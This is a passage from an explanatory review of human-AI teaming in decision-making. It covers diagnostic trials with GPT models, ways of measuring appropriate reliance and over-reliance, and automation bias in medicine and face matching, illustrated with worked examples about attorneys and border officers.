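The finding that pairs perform worse than the better partner alone is more certain than the size of the difference. When the researchers removed the 8 most unusual of the 54 experiments, the effect shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but remained clearly negative. The gain over people alone may be somewhat exaggerated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. This pattern can occur when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

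### Doctors diagnosing with GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran one of the best-known experiments with professionals. They randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose cases with either conventional resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, or those resources plus GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

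For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders who did not know each doctor's group marked every part, so the score measures reasoning as well as the final answer. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial does not rule out a moderate benefit.

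GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92 per cent, but this comes from only three runs through the cases, using instructions the researchers had refined. The doctors wrote their own instructions, and 14 of the 50 had used a language model at most once. They may have received worse advice than GPT-4 could give. If so, the gap between their scores and the model's comes partly from how they questioned it and partly from how they used its answers.

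### What later trials found

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors similar cases and a version of GPT-4 with preset instructions. The AI produced its own assessment, compared it with the doctor's and commented on where they disagreed. Some doctors saw the AI's assessment before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources. This fits the idea that poor instructions to the AI had held the earlier doctors back, although the new system also differed in other ways. The doctors who saw the AI's assessment second also got another look at each case, which may have helped by itself.

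*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gain and a larger shortfall with a newer model, GPT-5. The trial tested 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, on difficult written cases. One group saw the model's suggestions after giving a first answer. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

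| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, reasoning score | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% in the results, 90% in the abstract |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, top-three accuracy | 37% | 58% | 77% |

In the kidney trial, GPT-5 was right in 178 cases where the doctor's first answer was wrong. The doctors corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 uncorrected. A wrong suggestion led them to abandon only 1 of their 69 correct first answers. As in the clinical experiments that Campagner and colleagues analysed, the shortfall came mostly from doctors not taking good advice.

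Other trials found gains over unaided doctors. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 per cent. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial of 60 doctors who had all taken a course on AI. Those with a language model scored 71.4 per cent, and those without scored 42.6 per cent. Bentegeac and colleagues cite these scores as support for preparing users, but since both groups had taken the course, the comparison measures the effect of the model, not the training.

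Gains on written cases may not carry over to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed more than 9,000 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics, where some clinicians had a language model built into their record system. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the AI group but was still compatible with no effect. The clinicians with AI wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

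AI assistance can improve clinical notes more than it improves care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared health workers' care plans at two Nigerian clinics before and after feedback from a language model. Academic doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but doctors at the clinics, who examined the same patients, saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. A court that judged an AI tool only by how well its judges' written reasons read could likewise overestimate how much the tool improved their decisions.

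### Whether to remove the person

Human–AI pairs may do worse on average than the better of the two alone, but the better one is sometimes the person, as the judge was in the bail trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues. A pooled average doesn't show which side is better on an organisation's own cases, so the organisation has to find that out before deciding whether to remove the person.

The experiments also cover a narrow range of work. About 85 per cent of the effects in the 2024 analysis came from choices between fixed options, and the AI could complete every task alone. A lawyer may interview a client, check the documents and advise on a settlement, but software can do only some of this without her. An experiment on document checking may justify automating that step, but it provides little evidence about the rest of her job.

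Many participants were crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. In the 2026 analysis, they gained less from AI than other participants did, so professionals may gain more. The use of crowd workers can't be the whole explanation, because the doctors in the GPT-4 and GPT-5 trials also fell short of the AI.

Professionals may also know things that experiments leave out. In a typical experiment, the person and the machine see the same material, often after someone has edited it. Goh and colleagues note that clinicians had selected and summarised the information in their cases, so participants did not have to question a patient or decide what mattered. A judge who watches a witness give evidence also has information that a transcript does not contain, but Sarbin's study of college counsellors showed that professionals do not always use such information well.

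Accuracy also weights all errors equally. Suppose software alone makes 10 errors in 100 debt files, 4 of which approve a judgment that the evidence does not support and 6 of which delay a sound claim. An attorney with the software makes 12 errors, 1 wrongful approval and 11 delays. If a wrongful approval does five times as much harm as a delay, her errors do 16 units of harm and the software's do 26. Her errors do less total harm whenever a wrongful approval is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as a delay. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about bail and radiology, where a person may be worth keeping if she prevents a few very harmful errors.

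The time a system saves also matters. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 105,000 participants. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, and their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support than without it. A health service could reasonably adopt such a system without knowing whether it meets the test for synergy.

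Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline raise the different objection that many experiments do not give participants enough information for even a perfect reasoner to find the best answer. Suppose an attorney is 75 per cent sure that a file fails a requirement, and the software marks it "Satisfied". If the software is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of file and its errors are independent of hers, the chance that the file meets the requirement rises from 25 to 75 per cent, and she should switch. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time, the chance rises only to 33 per cent, and she should keep her answer. A participant who doesn't know the software's accuracy can't work out whether to switch.

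This objection weakens the claim that participants did worse than the AI because they reasoned badly, but they still did worse. Professionals often lack the same information at work, so they may also do worse than the AI until somebody provides it. The case for removing the person is therefore strongest when the organisation has tested the AI on its own cases and found that it performs much better, the person has no extra information, and different errors do similar harm.

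### When the AI is far ahead

As models improve, AI will be well ahead of the person on more tasks. Suppose an attorney alone is right on 800 of 1,000 files, a strong model is right on 970, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 218 files, of which the model gets 194 right and 24 wrong. As before, synergy requires her to overturn more of the model's wrong answers than its right ones.

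If she catches half of the errors, she can reject at most 11 right answers, so she must accept about 94 per cent of them. She therefore has to be more than eight times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. With software that is right on 900 files, just over twice as likely would be enough. The doctors in the kidney trial were far less selective than she would need to be, as they kept their own wrong answer in about half of the cases where GPT-5 was right.

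The possible gain also shrinks, since perfect choices would add only 24 right answers in 1,000. The attorney is more likely to get some of that gain if she overrides the model only when she has private information. If she overrides it on 10 files and is right on 8, the total rises from 970 right answers to 976.

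## Appropriate reliance and how it is measured

Whether a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone depends on which of the system's outputs the person accepts. Appropriate reliance means accepting an output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one.

### Trust and reliance

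Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance here means the act of accepting the system's output. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat over-reliance as something people do, whatever they feel about the system. One of their examples is a court brief that cited six cases invented by a language model. The lawyers relied on the model by filing the brief, and this would be true even if they had privately doubted it.

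Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance can each occur without the other two. An attorney who trusts the debt software may still decide every file from the exhibits alone, because she is accountable for the result. If she misreads an exhibit and rejects a correct "Satisfied", she trusts the software without relying on it. A colleague who thinks the software is poor may still rely on it and accept a wrong "Satisfied" because she has only four minutes to decide. If she has time to check the next file and rejects another wrong "Satisfied", this is appropriate reliance, even though she neither trusts the software nor accepts its output.

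A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected participants' opinions as well as measuring their behaviour.

### The four possible outcomes

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it, which gives four outcomes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) counted all four in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a study of 240 people with some experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each participant saw 16 listings, with photographs, specifications and advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and judged whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had set the right answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the advice was right exactly 75 per cent of the time. The table shows each outcome as a share of all judgements.

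| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 54.2% (appropriate) | 15.3% (over-reliance) |
| Rejected | 20.8% (under-reliance) | 9.7% (appropriate) |
| Total | 75% | 25% |

Participants were right in 63.9 per cent of their judgements, accepting correct advice in 54.2 per cent and rejecting wrong advice in 9.7 per cent. They would have been right in 75 per cent if they had always followed the advice. They rejected it in 30.5 per cent of their judgements, and about two-thirds of those rejections were mistakes.

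The four shares can be misleading on their own. Participants lost more right answers through under-reliance than through over-reliance, but they also received three times as much right advice as wrong advice. They rejected 28 per cent of the right advice and accepted 61 per cent of the wrong advice, so they handled wrong advice much worse.

The researchers also tested whether a more detailed display would help. GPT-5.1 had assessed each price from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone and from both together. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw the two separate assessments, a written explanation, or both. Accuracy rose from 61.8 per cent with the plainest display to 66.9 per cent with the most detailed one. Participants accepted 77 per cent of right advice with the most detailed display, up from 68 per cent, but they also accepted 65 per cent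 of wrong advice, up from 56 per cent. Accuracy improved because most of the advice was right. If only a quarter of it had been right, the same acceptance rates would have lowered accuracy from about 50 to 46 per cent.

The separate assessments made a difference only when they agreed. Seeing this agreement raised acceptance of right advice from 71 to 80 per cent and of wrong advice from 63 to 75 per cent. Yet the researchers had chosen the listings so that the advice was no more accurate when the assessments agreed. Both assessments came from the same model, so they could share mistakes. A court that showed its attorneys two outputs from one model might reassure them in the same way. The experiment is a limited guide to this, however, because it used lay participants and only 16 listings with wrong advice.

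### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Signal detection theory distinguishes between a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong (discrimination) and their general readiness to accept advice. It assumes that they accept a piece of advice if it seems plausible enough to them. Right advice seems more plausible on average, but some wrong advice seems plausible too.

Let *H* be the share of right advice that she accepts (the hit rate) and *F* the share of wrong advice that she accepts (the false-alarm rate). The standard formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are

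*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. *d′* measures discrimination as the distance, in standard deviations, between the average plausibility of right advice and that of wrong advice. *c* measures her readiness to accept advice as the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. It is negative if she accepts readily and positive if she is reluctant. Someone who accepts 84 per cent of right advice and 16 per cent of wrong advice has a *d′* of about 2 and a *c* of 0.

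In the car study, *H* was 54.2/75 = 0.72 and *F* was 15.3/25 = 0.61, giving a *d′* of 0.31 and a *c* of −0.44. Participants accepted advice readily but were poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. From the plainest display to the richest, *c* fell from −0.31 to −0.56, while *d′* rose from 0.31 to 0.38, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

With discrimination this weak, the best strategy for participants was to accept nearly everything, which would have scored 75 per cent. With a *d′* of 1 and the same readiness to accept, they would still have scored only about 75 per cent. With a *d′* of 2 and the best possible threshold, they would have scored about 87 per cent.

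An organisation needs to know whether the fault lies in people's readiness to accept AI advice or in their ability to tell good advice from bad, because the remedies differ. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) estimates both for ten sets of decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses and predictions of re-arrest. When people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, they were right 51 per cent of the time alone and the AI was right 87 per cent of the time, so they would have gained a lot just by accepting more advice. When they judged whether book reviews were positive or negative, they were right 88 per cent of the time alone and the AI 84 per cent. Their readiness to accept advice was already close to neutral, so any large gain had to come from better telling good advice from bad.

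### Whether the advice changed anyone's mind

Participants in the car study saw the advice from the start, so the researchers could not tell whether it had influenced them. Suppose someone ignored the advice and judged 60 per cent of the prices correctly, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. She would appear to accept 60 per cent of the right advice and 40 per cent of the wrong advice. Her *d′* would be 0.51, higher than the real participants'. When people decide only once, *d′* therefore partly measures how well they know the subject.

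Two-step experiments avoid this problem by recording the person's first answer. Researchers can then calculate the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. In the data Berger and colleagues pooled, the AI disagreed with the person and was right in about 21 of every 100 cases, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13. People switched to its answer in 34 per cent of the disagreements where it was right and 20 per cent of those where it was wrong, so the overall switch fraction was about 29 per cent.

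The switch fraction does not show whether people switched in the right cases. These people reached the correct answer in about 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements. Switching at random 29 per cent of the time would have produced about 15 correct answers, and always switching would have produced 21. The switch fraction also leaves out cases in which the person and the AI gave the same wrong answer.

Calculated from disagreements alone, these people's *d′* was about 0.43 and their *c* about 0.63. This *c* can't be compared with the car study's, although one suggests reluctance to accept advice and the other eagerness, because the car study also counted listings where the participant would have agreed with the AI anyway. The clinical experiments described earlier can be compared with each other. When the radiologists in the knee study first disagreed with the AI, they accepted 16 per cent of its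 right answers and 9 per cent of its wrong ones, giving a *d′* of 0.35 and a *c* of 1.17. For colorectal lesions, clinicians accepted 77 and 36 per cent, giving a *d′* of 1.10 and a *c* of −0.19. These clinicians were better than the radiologists at telling right advice from wrong, and much more willing to accept advice.

For numerical answers, the corresponding measure is the weight of advice introduced earlier, which as a formula is

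(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

An attorney who moves from $2,000 to $3,000 after advice of $4,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight is the same whether the records support $2,000, $3,000 or $4,000, so it doesn't measure whether she should have moved that far. An average can also hide differences in behaviour. A group averages 0.5 if everyone moves halfway, but also if half ignore the advice and half adopt it completely. The weight is undefined when the first answer equals the advice.

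### Reasonable decisions that turn out wrong

Suppose an attorney finds that an account statement supports the payment date, knows that the software is right on 95 per cent of such files, and accepts its answer of "Satisfied". An investigator later discovers that the statement was forged. The four-cell table counts her decision as over-reliance, although she had no good reason to reject the output. The table also counts it as appropriate reliance when a colleague accepts a correct output without opening the file.

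*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. For each case, the ideal decision-maker chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's. She knows how often each is right in cases that look like this one, but not which is right this time. A person over-relies by accepting the AI's answer in a larger share of disagreements than the ideal decision-maker would, and under-relies by accepting it in a smaller share. By this measure, the forged statement no longer counts against the attorney, because the ideal decision-maker would have accepted the output too.

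Suppose an attorney and her software agree on 60 of 100 files and are both right on 56 of those 60. They disagree on the other 40, which are of two kinds.

| Disagreements | Files | Software right | Attorney right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original creditor is suing | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Debt has been resold several times | 20 | 6 | 14 |

The attorney alone gets 72 files right, and the software alone gets 80. The ideal decision-maker follows the software when the original creditor is suing and the attorney when the debt has been resold, which gives 56 + 18 + 14 = 88 correct files. Nobody who had only this information could avoid the remaining 12 errors by choosing between the two answers.

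If the attorney accepts the software's answer in 15 disagreements of each kind, chosen at random, she can expect to get 78 files right, 10 fewer than the ideal. Guo and colleagues split this shortfall by calculating the best score anyone could get by accepting the software's answer equally often, here in 30 of the 40 disagreements. The best choice is to accept it for all 20 files from original creditors and 10 of the resold debts, which gives 84. The attorney therefore loses 88 − 84 = 4 files because she accepts too often (reliance loss) and 84 − 78 = 6 because she accepts in the wrong cases (discrimination loss). To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the ideal decision-maker's advantage over the better of the attorney and the software working alone, here 8 files.

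In one experiment, people answered questions from the American law school admission test with AI advice. The original researchers suspected that explanations had led participants to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that participants did accept the AI's answers too often, but that this barely hurt their performance. Accepting its answers on the wrong questions hurt their performance far more, so simply making them more sceptical would have helped little.

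The measured benefit of AI advice can also depend on how the question is asked. In an experiment on predicting re-arrest, participants with AI advice outperformed unaided people when they estimated a probability, but the two groups did about equally well when they answered yes or no. A court that asked its judges only for yes-or-no predictions might therefore underestimate how much they had learned from a risk score.

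The method is harder to apply to real files because nearly every file is unique, so nobody can observe how often the software is right on files exactly like it. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a range for the ideal score. They get the upper figure by assuming that each file's correct answer can be predicted from its details, which is too generous, and the lower figure by grouping similar files, which discards some information. Both figures use only recorded information, so an attorney who keeps her answer because she remembers a creditor's past conduct may seem to be choosing at random.

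### Repeated use

Most experiments measure people who have just started using the system, and their behaviour may change with use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They define four effects, illustrated below with invented figures for attorneys on their 200th file.

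| Access to the software | Right on the 200th file |
|---|---|
| Never | 80% |
| For the first time on this file | 86% |
| On every file so far | 82% |
| On the first 199 files, but not this one | 77% |

The immediate effect, which a single-session experiment would measure, is 86 − 80 = 6 points. The habituation effect, caused by repeated use, is 82 − 86 = −4 points. Their sum, the global effect, is only 2 points. The skilling effect is 77 − 80 = −3 points, so attorneys who lose the software do worse than those who never had it. The signs can also be reversed if a tool harms decisions at first but helps once people have learned to use it.

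Wang and Baiocchi model three ways people's behaviour might change. People may agree with the AI more and more, whether or not it is right, or increasingly ignore it after seeing its errors. Both are changes in readiness to accept its outputs. People may also learn to tell its right outputs from its wrong ones, which is a change in discrimination.

Running a longer trial does not necessarily solve the problem. Many trials randomly show the AI's output on some of each person's cases and hide it on others, so participants get less practice with it than they would in normal use. Suppose the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and constant use makes people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it, whether or not it is right. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, a long trial that shows the output on half of the cases would underestimate the effect on accuracy by 8 percentage points, and would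 also underestimate how often people come to accept wrong outputs. An analysis of the bail trial described earlier found no sign that seeing the score in one case affected later decisions, but the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the AI throughout, giving others no access, and having the rest gain or lose access at different times. In their simulations of growing agreement with the AI, this design needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the average effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation, even when constant use raised agreement by 20 points. It needed about 3,700 when constant use raised agreement by 5 points, far more people than a single court employs.

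## Automation bias, or accepting wrong outputs

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. People who increasingly agree with an AI system, whether or not it is right, may be showing this bias. Over-reliance refers only to the result, accepting a wrong output, and automation bias is one possible cause.

### Two officers and one passport

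Suppose a woman travels on her sister's passport, and the face recognition software at the border wrongly displays "match". Officer Reed compares the traveller's ears, eyes and jaw with the photograph, decides that she is the person pictured and lets her through. At the next border, the software wrongly displays "match" again, and Officer Shaw lets the woman through without looking at the photograph. Both officers over-relied on the software, but only Shaw let its output replace her own examination.

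If the software had displayed "no match", Shaw would have stopped the woman. If Reed would still have let her through, the software did not cause his error. But if a "no match" result would have led him to notice differences between the same two faces, the output affected how he weighed the evidence. That is automation bias too, and a supervisor would find it harder to detect than Shaw's, because Reed carried out every step of the check.

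Shaw's decision may even be sensible. If the software is wrong on one match in 2,000 and she misjudges one pair of faces in five, she will make fewer errors by accepting every match. Deferring to the software is then reasonable, but this depends on evidence about when it is accurate. If Shaw learned that the software often confuses sisters and still didn't look at the faces, her deference would no longer be justified. Her employer may also have put her there to catch the software's errors, and she can't catch any if she always defers. Because deference can be reasonable, a high rate of agreement between judges and a risk score is not enough to show automation bias.

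Complacency is failing to monitor a system one believes to be reliable. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. An attorney who accepts a wrong "Satisfied" from the debt software may be showing automation bias. If she overlooks a missing signature because no warning appeared, she may be showing complacency.

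Anchoring is the pull of a first figure on later estimates, whatever the figure's source. If an attorney sees an estimate of $4,000, then reads all the records, which support $3,000, and settles on $3,500, she may have anchored on the estimate. A colleague's guess could have had the same effect. Confirmation bias is a tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. It might lead an attorney who distrusts a creditor to accept a wrong "Not Satisfied" on that creditor's files but question a wrong "Satisfied". Automation bias would lead her to accept both.

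### Why people stop searching

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and explained both by how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete, people pay less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling. An attorney with four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements is in this position. The review found both problems among experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice or training does not eliminate them.

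*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes the conclusion of Skitka and colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or think hard about what they have. It also cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10 per cent, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

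People may also fail to use evidence they already have. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians information that contradicted an AI system's classifications. In two experiments, the physicians trusted the classifications and did not use the information to override them. In one experiment, they failed to notice that the treatment did not work at all.

Checking also takes time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites research showing that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. An attorney can confirm in seconds that a declaration is signed, but tracing a debt through three resales might use up her four minutes. If each check takes three minutes, she spends half an hour for each error she finds when the software is wrong on one file in ten, and five hours when it is wrong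 on one in 100.

A run of correct answers can make checking seem unnecessary. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
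|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. However, the gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column.

Fluent output may make automation bias worse. A colleague who is unsure will often hesitate or rephrase, while a language model can give a wrong answer in the same confident prose as a right one. Sánchez calls this a plausible reason to expect more automation bias with generative AI, but found no study that tested it directly.

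Some people also believe that technology removes human bias, a mistake psychologists call the technological protection fallacy. If this belief drives automation bias, people should follow advice more readily when they think it comes from a machine. Pearson, Dror and colleagues tested this in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026). They asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were photographs of real people or computer-generated images. Each face came with guidance, which half the participants believed came from AI and half believed came from humans. In both groups, the guidance was right for 40 faces and wrong for 40.

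Participants gave the same answer as wrong AI guidance for 17.9 of the 40 faces on average, compared with 16.7 for wrong human guidance. Overall agreement with the guidance did not differ significantly between the groups, so the results do not support the prediction. Among participants with AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real from generated faces. There was no such link with trust in humans among those with human guidance. The link with attitudes to AI is a correlation, and some other difference between the participants might explain it.

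Participants in a study by Pearson and colleagues agreed with right guidance on an average of 30.3 of 40 faces, and with wrong guidance on 17.3 of 40. The researchers found this encouraging, but most of the difference would have arisen without any guidance. In an earlier study, people without guidance judged these faces correctly about 67 per cent of the time, so their answers would have matched right guidance on about 27 faces and wrong guidance on about 13. The guidance therefore changed only about four answers in 40, whether it was right or wrong, and overall accuracy stayed at 66 per cent.

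Finally, an officer may check less because she assumes that the developer has tested the software, or that a colleague will catch any mistake. This diffusion of responsibility is plausible, but laboratory studies of AI advice provide little evidence for or against it, because participants usually decide alone and nobody suffers from their mistakes.

### Doctors given deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, held between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output. This training might be expected to protect them from accepting wrong outputs.

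Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional medical resources. Half of the doctors received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in marked the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis, as in the trial by Goh and colleagues. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

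| | Unchanged recommendations | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points in the reasoning score and 37 points in first-choice accuracy. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong recommendations may have been larger.

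The trial is strong evidence that wrong recommendations lead to worse diagnoses than right ones, even after training. Like the earlier trial in which every doctor had taken an AI course, it cannot show whether the training helped. It also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from right recommendations helping the other doctors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a separate simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level.

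The researchers attribute the loss to automation bias, but the scores alone don't show whether a doctor accepted a recommendation without reading it or checked it and missed the error. In the kidney trial described earlier, wrong suggestions almost never led doctors to abandon a correct first answer. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the suggestion may have protected them, but most were also specialists working on cases in their own field.

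*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up trial that tested whether cues about the AI's reliability would help doctors. In the trial, 72 doctors trained to use AI diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. Each rating was the average of assessments by three language models. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

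The result fits the idea that people over-rely on automated output partly because it gives no sign of doubt. But the traffic light is also an automated output. A doctor who rejected a recommendation because the light was red may have done no more checking than one who accepted it, and she would be misled whenever all three models made the same mistake.

### Operators who match faces

Face matching is a good test of automation bias because the evidence is on the screen and takes seconds to examine. Matching strangers' faces is also difficult, and people typically get 10 to 20 per cent of pairs wrong even with good photographs. When White and colleagues tested passport officers in 2014, the officers were no better on average than untrained people, and their individual scores ranged from 57 to 95 per cent.

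In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) asked volunteers recruited online to judge whether each of 84 pairs of photographs showed the same person. The volunteers judged these pairs alone, then another 84 with a computer's verdict of "same" or "different" on the screen. Carragher and Hancock based the verdicts on real recognition software. Because that software had made no errors on these pairs, they reversed some of its verdicts, mostly for the pairs closest to its threshold between "same" and "different". They told most participants exactly how accurate the verdicts would be, and asked them to correct any errors.

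| Simulated system | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate, verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Very accurate, verdict and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Less accurate, verdict only | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Poor, verdict only | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |

The accurate systems helped people, but people using a system did much worse than the system alone. With the most accurate system and no similarity score, participants made about 14 errors in 84 pairs, although only 2 of the system's verdicts were wrong. At least 12 of those errors must have come from rejecting correct verdicts, so under-reliance was the larger problem.

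The same participants also accepted wrong verdicts. When the system wrongly labelled two different people "same", accuracy on those pairs fell by about 15 percentage points compared with unaided judgements. It fell by about 3 points in a control group that saw no verdicts. The estimate is rough because it comes from just two pairs, one in each set of photographs.

Another of their experiments provides clearer evidence of automation bias. The system gave wrong verdicts on 8 of the 84 pairs. These 8 were chosen because more than 89 per cent of people judged them correctly without help, so participants should have been able to correct nearly all of the errors and do better than the system. Instead, they often accepted the wrong verdicts, overruled many right ones and were again less accurate than the system.

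Participants were less willing to follow the poor system than the one that was 92.9 per cent accurate. Their accuracy hardly changed when they used the poor system, but it would have fallen by up to about 9 points if they had switched to its answers as readily. Carragher and Hancock found a similar result when they told a new group only that the system would be right on "most" pairs. They suggest that participants judged its quality from mistakes they could see for themselves.

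That defence depends on the mistakes being visible. Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, gave people 30 pairs of faces that were either moderately difficult or hard to match. Participants answered, saw a suggestion with a similarity score, and could then change their answer. The researchers altered the scores to create systems that were right 95, 50 or 5 per cent of the time.

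| System's accuracy | Moderate pairs: before and after advice | Hard pairs: before and after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% to 80% | 58% to 65% |
| 50% | 69% to 66% | 55% to 56% |
| 5% | 64% to 61% | 54% to 38% |

People with the worst system lost a net 16 points on the hard pairs, or about 30 per cent of the answers they had first got right, and 3 points on the moderate pairs. Participants rated the accurate system as more useful than the inaccurate ones after the moderate pairs, but their ratings differed much less after the hard pairs. People were therefore less able to judge the advice on the hard pairs, where they needed it more.

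Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues also tested a system that began at 95 per cent accuracy, then dropped to 50 and finally to 5. On the moderate pairs, the accuracy of participants who did not know that the system would change fell from 71 to 67 per cent after advice. Among those who received a notice at each change, it fell from 70 to 69 per cent, even though the notice didn't say whether the new system was better or worse. The researchers conclude that early success can lead to automation bias and that a simple notice can reduce it. Each group had only 20 people, and individuals differed widely, so the result is a better reason to run a larger trial than to adopt a procedure. The loss of 16 points is also not an estimate of what happens in practice, because no agency would knowingly use a system that was wrong 95 per cent of the time.

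### When wrong matches are rare

Half of the pairs in Carragher and Hancock's experiments showed different people, whereas at a border nearly every traveller is the person in the passport. Suppose software makes 10,000 comparisons, 1 per cent of them involving impostors, and that it misses 5 per cent of the impostors and correctly passes 99 per cent of the genuine travellers.

| | "Match" | "No match" | Total |
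|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine travellers | 9,801 | 99 | 9,900 |
| Impostors | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 9,806 | 194 | 10,000 |

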